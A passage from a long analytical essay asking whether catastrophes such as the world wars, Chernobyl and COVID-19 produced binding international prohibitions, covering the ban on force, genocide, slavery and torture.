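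Some researchers doubt that there was a turning point. Bradley reports that the political scientists Gary Goertz, Paul Diehl and Alexandru Balas see the norm against conquest as developing over many years. Bear Braumoeller found "essentially no change" in the trend of the use of force over two hundred years, according to the Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?* Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist whom Nautilus interviewed, estimated in 2018 that the peace between the great powers would have to last roughly another century before statisticians could rule out luck. Long periods of peace have also happened without a ban. Glennon points out that Europe had no general war between 1815 and 1914, when starting one was legal.

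### What each date would mean

If the change dates from 1928, it came after the First World War and before the Second. Mueller's date of about 1918 and Mulder's of 1921 put it even closer to the First World War. If it came in 1945 or 1948, states broke the promise they made in 1928 and changed their behaviour only after a much worse war.

All of these dates fall after at least one catastrophe, which fits the catastrophe claim, but part of the decline in conquest began before 1914. Mulder uses Hathaway and Shapiro's own data to show that states conquered roughly 22 million square kilometres between 1870 and 1900, about two-thirds of everything they took between 1816 and 1928. Most of this was colonial conquest. The pace then dropped steeply, and by the 1920s it was back to the level of the 1820s. Mulder's explanations include the shrinking supply of land to conquer and the growing appeal of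 economic influence without formal rule, so the early decline owed little to any prohibition.

Mulder also argues that the Pact was a conservative treaty for the European empires. They controlled more of the world than ever when it was signed, and it outlawed future conquest without undoing past conquest. On this view, the First World War only partly explains why states signed, because the governments with the most territory also had good reason to keep borders as they were.

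The historian Daniel Gorman wrote in the roundtable that without the Second World War, the Pact was unlikely to have ended aggressive war as a normal part of international life. Hathaway and Shapiro replied that they did not disagree, and called it tragic that fulfilling the Pact's promise had taken another world war and 70 million lives. Even the leading advocates of 1928 as the turning point therefore accept that most states began to follow the rule only after a second catastrophe.

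### Does the rule weaken as memory fades?

Lawyers were already declaring Article 2(4) dead when most people who remembered the Second World War were still alive. If states accepted the rule because of that catastrophe, one might have expected it to weaken later, as those people died. In 1970 the American international lawyer Thomas Franck argued in *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* that the drafters had planned for open invasions like Germany's, but guerrilla wars had followed instead, in which outsiders armed both sides and it was hard to tell who had attacked first. Nuclear weapons had made waiting for the first blow seem suicidal. The superpowers had also used regional organisations as cover for invading their neighbours, as the United States did in the Dominican Republic in 1965 and the Soviet Union did in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

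Louis Henkin, another American international lawyer, replied in 1971 that the article was far from dead. He objected that Franck had judged the rule only by its failures. Its successes are much harder to count, because wars that governments decide not to start leave no record.

The ban failed many times. Glennon cites a 2004 UN panel, which reported that states used force 200 times between 1945 and 1989 by one count and 680 times by another. Franck was still pessimistic in 1987, writing that states had ignored the rules with impunity in at least 200 conflicts.

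These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that memory of the war protected the rule. Many of the leaders who broke the rule had experienced the war themselves. Anthony Eden, who had helped negotiate the Charter's exceptions in San Francisco as British foreign secretary, sent troops into Egypt as prime minister in 1956. Leonid Brezhnev, who ordered the invasion of Czechoslovakia, had served in the Red Army throughout the war with Germany.

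Memory of the Second World War may have done more to discourage annexation, though there are too few cases to show a trend. When Iraq declared Kuwait its nineteenth province in 1990, a large coalition expelled its army within seven months. The American and French presidents, George H. W. Bush and François Mitterrand, had both served in the war. Vladimir Putin, who ordered the seizure of Crimea in 2014, was born in 1952. But he had not forgotten the war. He told Russians that the 2022 invasion of Ukraine was meant to "denazify" the country, so people can remember a catastrophe and still draw the wrong lesson from it.

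### Ukraine, Iran and Venezuela

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, claiming self-defence under Article 51, and vetoed the Security Council's draft resolution against it. A week later the General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5. That autumn Russia declared four more Ukrainian provinces part of its territory, and the Assembly rejected the annexation by 143 votes to 5. In February 2025 the United States changed its position and voted with Russia against a resolution that Ukraine and its European allies had proposed. The resolution passed by only 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions.

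In August 2025 Hathaway and Patrick wrote that three of the Security Council's five permanent members seemed willing to abandon the ban on force. They thought Putin was close to a settlement that would leave him in control of much of the land he had taken. They also pointed to China's military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, and to Donald Trump's refusal to rule out taking Greenland and the Panama Canal by force.

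The United States has since used force more openly. In June 2025 it had already bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, after Israel began attacking Iran, and told the Security Council it was acting in collective self-defence. On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The administration called this a law enforcement operation, though Trump also said the United States would run the country for a time. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign against Iran, which killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

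None of these American operations annexed territory, so none would count as a conquest in Hathaway and Shapiro's data. They are still hard to defend under the Charter. Drug trafficking isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and a criminal charge in New York gives no right to bomb another country's capital. This is the kind of exception that the American delegate at San Francisco had tried to rule out. Trump backed away from a threat over Greenland, saying at Davos in January 2026 that he would not use force to take it, after strong opposition from Denmark and other European allies.

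### Collapse or survival

Hathaway and Shapiro compare breaches of the ban with ordinary crime. They note that American police recorded more than a million violent crimes in 2014, yet nobody concludes that the laws against violence have failed. Glennon, who argues that the ban has collapsed, answers that states, unlike burglars, make the law they are breaking, partly through what they do. If enough states break a rule for long enough, they may change it or end it.

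The standard reply to Glennon's view comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbours. The judges held that states need not obey a rule perfectly for it to be customary law, and that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception confirms the rule. Glennon's view also faces a technical obstacle, because the ban on aggression is on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms, and breaches by a few powerful states are not enough to replace such a norm.

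The Court's reasoning works only while governments still offer legal excuses, as Russia did in 2022 and the United States did over Iran. Hathaway and Patrick worry that even this pretence may be ending. They describe how states that stop trusting the law could build up their armies, frighten their neighbours and weaken the law further. They still think it is too simple to call the prohibition a failure, and they consider a complete collapse unlikely. They expect a messier outcome in which regional powers dominate their neighbours and wars become more frequent.

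The next few years may also help to settle an older disagreement. Hathaway and Shapiro wrote in 2017 that the system depended on the United States' willingness to uphold it. Mueller thought that peace between states rested on a general distaste for war and would survive an American withdrawal. If Mueller is right, other countries should continue to refrain from attacking their neighbours even while the United States breaks the ban on force.

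Whether governments recognize conquests will matter at least as much as how many invasions occur. The United States recognized Israel's sovereignty over the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's over Western Sahara in 2020, and both states had taken the land by force. If governments generally accepted Russia's title to the Ukrainian provinces, Stimson's 1932 penalty of non-recognition would lose most of its effect, and states might again benefit from conquest.

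## Why did 1945 produce binding prohibitions when other catastrophes did not?

Catastrophe alone is not enough to produce a universal prohibition. The victors of the First World War wrote a League of Nations Covenant that still allowed some wars, and no nuclear-armed state has ever accepted a general ban on nuclear weapons. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the treaty that governments negotiated afterwards contains nothing like Article 2(4). Political scientists and lawyers have offered several accounts of what else is needed.

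### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon proposed one of the most widely used accounts of policymaking in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon described three streams that mostly flow separately: problems that compete for officials' attention, proposals that specialists work on, and politics. A policy window is a short period in which determined people, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, can join the three. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists elections, interest groups, public mood and even the appointment of a new judge among the things that can move the politics stream.

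On this account, a disaster supplies only the problem. For a binding prohibition to follow, somebody must already have a workable proposal, and the politics must favour it. The UN Charter fits this account well, because its main proposals were ready before the conference met and the wartime alliance still held.

But policy windows are easy to find after the event. DeLeo and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 articles applying Kingdon's ideas, which found that analysts use his terms but not his definitions. Thomas Birkland, who adapted the theory to accidents and natural disasters, writes in *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process* that his original models included the features of the event but not the state of policy and politics. Kingdon was also explaining how issues reach a government's agenda, and researchers have only recently extended his theory to international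 bodies, mainly the European Union.

### The winner's windfall

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) puts power at the centre of its account of how states rebuilt international order after great wars, above all in 1815, 1919 and 1945. Victory gives a state a "windfall" of power. The winner can then dominate other states, withdraw, or build an order that they will accept and that will last when its own power declines.

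To build a lasting order, the winner of a major war has to convince weaker states that it will neither bully nor desert them. It joins institutions that limit its own freedom, and in return the weaker states commit themselves to the order. Ikenberry expects this bargain to be easier when the winner is far ahead of everyone else, because it can more easily give up short-term gains and weaker states have more reason to want limits on it. He also thinks democracies make more believable promises. In his view, no state had ever emerged so dominant from so large a war as the United States did in 1945, and none had tried to build so many institutions.

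The bargaining at San Francisco seems to fit Ikenberry's theory well, since small states accepted the veto and got explicit protection of their territory in return. But the theory works best for institutions that the United States shared with other democracies, such as NATO. Article 2(4) also bound the Soviet Union, which was neither a democracy nor a weak state looking for reassurance from Washington. *Pushing Restraint*, a review in The National Interest, calls Ikenberry's central statement about the three settlements "unexceptionable" and questions whether it has much content.

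### Grotian moments

Customary international law normally takes decades to form. The traditional standard was at least forty years of practice in French courts and thirty in German doctrine. Michael Scharf, an American law professor, argues in *Accelerated Formation of Customary International Law* (2014) that a rule can form much faster, and with much less practice, when the international system is changing fundamentally. He calls such an episode a "Grotian moment", a phrase the scholar Richard Falk coined after the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius.

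Scharf used the idea in 2008, when he worked for the prosecution at the tribunal for the leaders of the Khmer Rouge, who had ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. The prosecutors wanted to hold each defendant responsible for crimes that others had committed as part of a shared plan. They had to show that customary law already allowed this in 1975, and nearly all their precedents came from the trials after the Second World War. Scharf argued in his brief that Nuremberg had been a Grotian moment. The investigating judges accepted that this form of liability applied, but a higher chamber later refused to extend it to crimes outside the plan, even if a defendant could have foreseen them.

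Nuremberg is Scharf's model case of customary law forming quickly. The General Assembly affirmed its principles about nineteen months after the German surrender, when very little state practice supported them, and international courts have since treated them as customary law. Governments accepted the principles quickly, but the ideas behind them were older than 1945, when Scharf starts counting. The claim that ministers could be held personally responsible for killing their own country's subjects was by then thirty years old.

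His other cases are awkward for the idea that new law needs a catastrophe. He counts three more successes:

- In 1945 President Truman claimed the oil and gas under the seabed off the American coast. Within five years half of the world's coastal states had made similar claims.
- In 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted principles for outer space, after a few dozen flights by two countries.
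- In 1995 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that individuals could be guilty of war crimes in a civil war.

Only the last was a response to mass killing. New technology drove the other two.

Scharf also describes two moments that failed to produce new law. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia without the Security Council's approval to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. Many governments sympathised, but the main ones involved called it an exceptional case and did not claim a general right to intervene. After the United States gave humanitarian reasons, among others, for invading Iraq in 2003, the UN's members reaffirmed that humanitarian intervention needed the Council's authorisation. The second moment followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which brought wide support for American self-defence in Afghanistan against al-Qaeda, a group rather than a state. The Bush administration then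 claimed such broad rights that support fell away, and the International Court of Justice kept to the older rule in 2004 and 2005.

Both failures would have loosened the ban on force. A shock can therefore create pressure for new permissions as well as new prohibitions, and after 2001 the pressure was mostly for permissions.

Scharf treats fundamental change as a third element of custom, alongside states' practice and their acceptance of it as law. It may be simpler to see it as one circumstance that affects how much practice is enough, since lawyers have never agreed on an amount. Either way, the concept explains fast changes better than it predicts them. Scharf himself urges caution, and his guesses about the next case have been rising seas and, in *Will Climate Change Be the Next Grotian Moment?* (2024), climate change more broadly.

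### What came together in 1945

These accounts suggest that five factors produced the settlement of 1945. The most obvious is the shock of the war. Nearly every government at San Francisco had been at war, and many of their countries had been occupied.

The total defeat of the Axis mattered more for the trials than for the ban on force. In 1945, unlike in 1919, the Allies held Germany's surviving leaders in prison. The defeat also kept the states most likely to object to the ban away from the conference.

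A few victors also held most of the power in 1945. Once Washington, Moscow and London agreed, other governments could improve the Charter but not replace it. Wilson's position in 1919 was weaker, and Cohrs writes in *The New Atlantic Order* that Wilson could not compel the leaders of Britain and France to accept an American kind of peace.

The drafts were also ready, because earlier events had shown lawyers and officials what to fix. Finally, staying out of a world organization had lost most of its support in the United States, which had stayed out of the League and been attacked anyway. The Senate, which had rejected the Covenant in 1919 and 1920, approved the UN Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2.

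Other crises had some of these ingredients but never all of them.

| Case | Shock | Opponents defeated | Power concentrated | Draft ready | Alternative discredited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement of 1945 | Tens of millions dead | Completely | Yes, in three governments | Yes | Largely | Ban on force; trials for aggression and crimes against humanity |
| Settlement of 1919 | About 15 million dead | Yes, but Germany kept its own government | No, the victors disagreed | For a league, but not for new crimes | Partly | Covenant that still allowed some wars |
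| Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan, 1945–46 | Perhaps 200,000 dead | Japan was, the Soviet Union was not an enemy | Only in atomic weapons | Two rival drafts | No | No agreement |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Near miss | No | Between two rivals | Yes, for a test ban | Partly | Hotline and partial test ban, then the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Fear, but little physical harm | Not relevant | No | Not for a treaty | No | American reforms and voluntary reviews abroad |
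| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe | Not relevant | No | Yes, for warning and assistance | Yes, official secrecy | Two conventions |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Millions dead | Not relevant | No | Only older health rules | Disputed | Pandemic Agreement, without a comparable ban |

The scale of a catastrophe is a poor guide to the legal response. The First World War inspired what *How Woodrow Wilson Lost the Peace* (The American Interest, 2019) calls "a near universal conviction" that such carnage must never happen again, yet no effective international order followed. Chernobyl harmed far fewer people than COVID-19 but produced binding law much sooner.

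### The bomb and the Baruch Plan

The case of atomic weapons suggests that mass harm is not enough to produce a ban. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution, which the Soviet Union voted for, set up a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments.

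The American proposal began as a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The group doubted that inspectors could stop a country from turning a civilian atomic industry to military use, so it wanted an international authority to own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. Any such plant run by a single country would then itself be a warning.

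In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a tougher version. It added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the controls were working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a different plan. His draft convention would have banned making, storing and using atomic weapons, required states to destroy existing ones within three months, and called any violation a serious crime against humanity. The draft was short and universal, left controls for later, and relied on each government's word for its main obligation.

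Neither side could accept the order of steps the other proposed. The American plan would have let foreigners run Soviet industry and prevented Moscow from building a bomb while Washington still had some. The Soviet plan would have had the United States destroy its bombs in return for a promise. American forces tested two more atomic bombs in the Pacific that July while the commission was meeting. In December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

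There was a recent catastrophe, a forum and a choice of drafts, but no agreement that atomic weapons were bad to have. In August 1945 a Gallup poll found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of using the bomb. The prohibitions that states agreed in 1945 mostly covered things that the Axis had done and that the victors did not plan to do, or thought they could avoid answering for. A ban on atomic weapons would have taken away something that one great power had and another badly wanted. When states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, no nuclear-armed state joined.

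### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and sent its navy to stop further deliveries. After almost two weeks the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Soviet forces shot down an American pilot, but nobody fired a nuclear weapon, so the crisis was a near miss.

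The law that followed was modest. In June 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications link, the hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, describes these steps as groundwork for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the strategic arms agreements of 1972. On this view, a single near miss led to international cooperation in stages.

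The proposals were older than the crisis. The three governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, partly because radioactive fallout had alarmed people around the world, but they could not agree on how many inspections were needed to check for secret underground explosions. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, and the final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks. In December 1961, ten months before the crisis, the General Assembly had unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a non-proliferation agreement.

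The crisis probably made the leaders of both countries readier to settle. It also shows that fear of harm can partly substitute for actual harm in bringing states to agree, though these leaders knew what had happened to Hiroshima. But the superpowers agreed only to terms that required them to give up very little. Each carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign the test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade other members to acquire nuclear weapons and let five states keep theirs in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament.

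### Two nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a cooling fault and operator mistakes. It released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but The Option Space reports that about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident, had opened twelve days earlier.

American regulators rewrote their rules on training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that promotes and monitors civil nuclear power, began offering safety reviews to governments that asked for them. Nobody negotiated a treaty. The Option Space says this was because the radiation did not reach another country and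 the Americans could fix the faults themselves.

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material from Belarus to Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet government said nothing at first. It admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure, after workers at Sweden's Forsmark power station noticed high radiation levels on 28 April. Soviet officials gave a full account in Vienna in late August.

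A month later, exactly five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. One requires a state to warn others promptly about an accident that could spread harmful radiation across a border, and it came into force the following month. The other sets up a way to request and provide help. The Option Space credits the speed mostly to the agency, which already had the Soviet Union as a member, experts whom both sides of the Cold War trusted, and lawyers who could draft a treaty.

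The IAEA had already written much of the text before Chernobyl. In 1984 and 1985, after Three Mile Island, it published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting releases that cross borders. Chernobyl led governments to make these rules binding. This is good evidence that a catastrophe can determine which existing drafts governments adopt.

But the Chernobyl conventions were much easier for governments to accept than a ban. They did not oblige any government to close a reactor or change its design, and Ukraine ran the plant's last working reactor until December 2000. A state asked for help may decide that it can't provide any, and the duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Every government could expect to gain from its neighbours' warnings, and giving a warning risked mainly embarrassment. Governments did not adopt a general safety convention until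 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties. Chernobyl is therefore weaker evidence that catastrophe produces prohibitions than the conventions' five-month timetable suggests.

### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic had led, directly or indirectly, to almost 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Governments had had warning from smaller outbreaks. SARS, a respiratory disease that spread between continents in 2003, led them to revise the International Health Regulations in 2005. The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 brought calls for better coordination but no new treaty.

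In December 2021 the WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and they adopted the text in May 2025. The United States, which had announced that it was leaving the organisation, took no part in the final stage of the talks. The agreement covers prevention, the sharing of vaccines and medicines, and access to samples of dangerous pathogens. Governments had not settled the details of the access system, and they decided that the agreement could not open for signature until they had. The text explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

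The result was weak partly because governments disagreed about the cause. The Option Space contrasts the fallout from Chernobyl, which scientists could trace to one reactor, with the unresolved dispute over whether the virus spread naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory. Without an agreed cause, it was hard to say what a ban should forbid. The dispute also added to the hostility between the United States and China. Rich countries had bought most of the early vaccine supply, and their voters rewarded them for it, so poorer countries had good reason to doubt promises of sharing.

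### Testing the five conditions

The Option Space wrote its study to find out whether a serious AI incident would lead to an international agreement. It uses "warning shot" broadly, for any event that makes an extreme future risk vivid, including disasters as bad as Chernobyl. It concludes that such events are more likely to produce agreements when five conditions already hold:

- A capable institution exists that can bring governments together and draft a text.
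- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' political incentives are aligned.
- Technical or policy solutions are available.

Its clearest success besides Chernobyl is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. The table compares the cases here against the conditions and adds the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident.

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Solution available | Agreement |
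|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding prohibitions |
| Baruch Plan | Only just created | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | None |
| Cuban missile crisis | Yes | Yes | Only threatened | Partly | Yes | Partial prohibitions |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly domestic | None |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding duties |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Voluntary plan |
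| COVID-19 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Treaty text, details unsettled |

An existing institution seems to help states agree on binding rules faster, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The League of Nations was unable to draft anything in 1945, and the victors built a replacement. The IAEA was as ready after Fukushima as after Chernobyl, but when Switzerland proposed strengthening the nuclear safety convention, governments instead adopted a non-binding declaration in 2015. Harm across borders isn't strictly necessary either, since a shared threat was enough in 1963. Uncertainty about the cause slowed the pandemic talks but didn't stop them.

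Political alignment fits the outcome best, but the explanation is partly circular because people tend to infer the alignment from the fact that governments agreed. In May 1986, while Moscow was still playing down the Chernobyl accident, few observers would have described Soviet and Western incentives as aligned.

It is more useful to ask how much the governments strong enough to block a rule would have to give up under it, which can be judged in advance. Warning neighbouring countries about an accident requires little. The superpowers gave up little by ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere once they could test underground, but they would have given up a great deal by renouncing the bomb. The ban on force seemed to demand a large sacrifice, but the great powers could accept it because they had a veto, self-defence remained lawful, and the war had left most of them with little appetite for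 conquest.

The conditions also rest on few cases, and The Option Space chose those cases partly because people who work on AI policy often mention them. It counts agreements of any kind, so a duty to share information counts as much as a prohibition. It also treats the response to SARS as short of a new binding treaty, although the revised health regulations bind nearly every country. It acknowledges that the conditions overlap and calls them "a rough map", not a predictive model. They are more useful as a list of things to prepare than as a forecast.

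### What a focus on crises leaves out

Every comparison above starts from a dramatic event and then looks for the law that followed. Hilary Charlesworth, an Australian scholar who is now a judge at the International Court of Justice, thinks international lawyers do this too much. In *International Law* (2025), a reprint of a 2002 article, she calls the field "a discipline of crisis" and uses the arguments over Kosovo to show the problems with this approach.

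International lawyers, she writes, treated disputed facts about the crisis as settled, including how many Kosovo Albanians Serbian forces had killed before the bombing. They reduced the choice to bombing or doing nothing. They rarely built on what scholars had written about earlier interventions, and they paid little attention to how the crisis had come about. The 1995 Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia, helped to cause it by leaving Kosovo out and strengthening Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader.

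Her criticism applies to the catastrophe claim because anyone who begins with catastrophes will find them behind most of the law and overlook the work done in between. For example, the law made in the five months after Chernobyl seems to have come from nothing if one overlooks the IAEA's guidelines of 1984 and 1985. She doesn't deny that crises change the law, and her article doesn't show that quiet periods produce prohibitions as strong as those of 1945.

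She also asks why some kinds of mass harm never become a crisis for lawyers. While they were arguing about Kosovo, 1.2 billion people were living on less than a dollar a day and almost 34 million had HIV or AIDS. Harm on that scale lasts for decades and has no single date, so it seldom opens a policy window.

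## Did the other core prohibitions also begin in a catastrophe?

States have nevertheless banned some kinds of harm that went on for generations. Slavery is the clearest example, and its prohibition is one of eight norms that the International Law Commission listed as peremptory in 2022. The other seven are the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid; the basic rules of humanitarian law, which limit how wars are fought; and the right of self-determination. If core prohibitions need a sudden catastrophe, all eight should have followed one.

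### How the Commission made its list

The idea of a peremptory norm entered treaty law in 1969, in Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Many newly independent states supported the article, which gave weaker countries grounds to challenge agreements that stronger ones had pressed on them. France thought the concept was too vague and cast the only vote against the convention.

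The International Law Commission had drafted Article 53 three years earlier, without a list of peremptory norms. In 2019 its special rapporteur on those norms, the South African lawyer Dire Tladi, explained to the Commission that members had feared a list would cause long arguments and thought readers would misunderstand the status of anything left out. Their commentary called the Charter's law on the use of force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory norm and mentioned several other candidates, including the slave trade, piracy, genocide and self-determination.

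Tladi wavered over whether to include a list in the new project. One former member joked that writing it would take either five minutes or fifty years. The International Law Commission took a quick route, copying the norms from its earlier work, chiefly a 2001 text on the responsibility of states, without applying its own two-part test to them. Marco Vöhringer's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021) called the list the project's "Achilles' heel" for this reason. In 2022 the drafting committee's chair told the Commission that the choice was to keep the list almost unchanged or delete it.

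The list is also incomplete, as the International Law Commission acknowledges. In 1976, for example, the Commission treated a ban on massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas as peremptory, but that ban is not among the eight. In 2019, a delegate whose government opposed any list told the UN General Assembly's legal committee that a list would probably make it harder for other norms to gain the same status.

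### How long each prohibition took

The table shows the number of years from the first prominent proposal for an international rule to when a general rule became binding on states. Both dates are debatable for most of the norms, so the figures are rough.

| Norm | First proposal | Binding law | Years | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 1918 | 1929 for states, 1945 as a crime | 11 and 27 | Catastrophe |
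| Crimes against humanity | 1915 | 1945 | 30 | Catastrophe |
| Genocide | 1933 | 1951 | 18 | Catastrophe |
| Humanitarian law: care of wounded soldiers | 1862 | 1865 | 3 | Catastrophe |
| Humanitarian law: no bombing of civilians | 1923 | 1978 | 55 | Catastrophe, then a long delay |
| Slavery | 1814 | 1927 | 113 | Long campaign |
| Torture | 1948 | 1976 | 28 | Long campaign |
| Racial discrimination and apartheid | 1919 | 1969 | 50 | Shift in power |
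| Self-determination | 1917 | By 1965 | 48 | Shift in power |

### The prohibitions that followed wars

The First World War prompted the first serious proposals to punish aggression and crimes against humanity, and the Second World War led to the trials.

Humanitarian law began with a single battle. Henri Dunant, a Geneva businessman, saw thousands of wounded men untended at Solferino in northern Italy in June 1859. He published a book about it in 1862, and two years later twelve governments signed the first Geneva Convention. Later wars added to the rules, but not always quickly. In 1923 a commission of lawyers at The Hague drafted a ban on bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but governments did not adopt it. Bombing then killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War. Britain and the United States had done much of that bombing, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 mostly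 protected civilians in enemy hands, not civilians under air attack. States did not agree on a general treaty ban on attacking civilians until 1977.

The genocide ban allows an unusually direct comparison, because Raphael Lemkin proposed much the same rule before and after a catastrophe. Lemkin, a public prosecutor in Warsaw, had been troubled since his student days that no international law covered the killing of the Armenians. His 1933 paper for a conference of criminal lawyers in Madrid proposed two new international crimes. "Barbarity" meant destroying racial, religious or social groups, and "vandalism" meant destroying their culture. Hitler had been in power for nine months, and Poland was trying to improve its relations with Germany. The Polish government kept Lemkin from travelling, and the conference shelved his proposal.

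Lemkin escaped from Poland after the German invasion and reached the United States in 1941. He coined the word "genocide" in a book published in 1944. The Nuremberg prosecutors used it in their indictment, but the judges left it out of their verdict. Lemkin, who had lost 49 relatives, went to the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 1946 and persuaded Cuba, India and Panama to sponsor a resolution. On 11 December the Assembly unanimously declared genocide a crime under international law.

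Lemkin spent the next two years helping with the first draft of a treaty and lobbying delegates, without holding any government post. The Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention on 9 December 1948 by 56 votes to none, and it came into force in 1951. It applies in peace as well as war, which closed the gap that the Nuremberg judges had left. Governments removed the protection of political groups, which the Soviet Union opposed, and the clause on destroying a culture, which the United States, Britain and France opposed. Critics might have used both provisions against these governments, which kept the part that best described what Germany had done.

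The comparison isn't perfect, because the Madrid lawyers could not have made binding law even if they had liked the proposal. By 1946 Lemkin could also lobby a world assembly, and there was no German government to offend. Still, it is hard to believe he would have won a unanimous vote without the Holocaust.

The prohibitions on aggression, crimes against humanity and genocide all entered international law largely because of the same two wars, so they are closer to one piece of evidence for the catastrophe claim than to three.

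### Slavery

Traders had been shipping enslaved Africans across the Atlantic for more than 250 years when twelve men, most of them Quakers, founded a society in London in 1787 to end the trade. They collected petitions, published diagrams of packed slave ships and encouraged people to boycott sugar. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791, defeated British and French armies, and founded Haiti in 1804.

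Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. After tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, it voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. It paid slave owners £20 million in compensation but did not compensate the people they had enslaved.

Britain now had a commercial as well as a moral reason to stop other countries' traders, because rival planters could still import enslaved people. The British government raised the issue at the peace talks of 1814, while abolitionists at home gathered hundreds of thousands of signatures. In February 1815 the powers at the Congress of Vienna condemned the trade as repugnant to humanity, but they set no date for ending it.

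Britain then signed treaties with individual countries that let its navy search their ships and sent captured slave ships to courts with judges from both countries. It paid Spain £400,000 for one such treaty in 1817. When Brazil failed to stop its traders, British warships entered Brazilian harbours in 1850 and seized or burned slave ships. Brazil passed an effective ban that September. The United States, which had objected to British searches in 1858, accepted them by treaty in 1862, after most of the slave states had left the Union.

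Under Article 2(4), Britain could not lawfully have raided those harbours. One core prohibition therefore advanced partly through conduct that another now forbids.

The first general treaty against slavery itself was the League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926. By then most countries had abolished slavery at home, including the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Even so, the parties promised to end it only "progressively and as soon as possible", and they allowed forced labour for public purposes, which colonial governments relied on. The convention turned the results of a long campaign into a general rule, without a sudden disaster to prompt it.

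### Torture

Torture is a mixed case. In 1948, partly in response to Nazi rule, the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which said that nobody should be tortured. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, made this a binding ban when it came into force in 1976. But neither text required governments to prosecute torturers, and the French army's torture of prisoners in Algeria in the 1950s did not lead to a new treaty.

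The stronger law against torture came from a few governments and a private campaign. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Commission of Human Rights found that the regime was torturing prisoners. Greece left the Council of Europe in 1969 before the other members could suspend it. Østberg's *The Question of Torture* describes the part Scandinavian governments played in the Greek case, a 1975 UN declaration and the 1984 convention.

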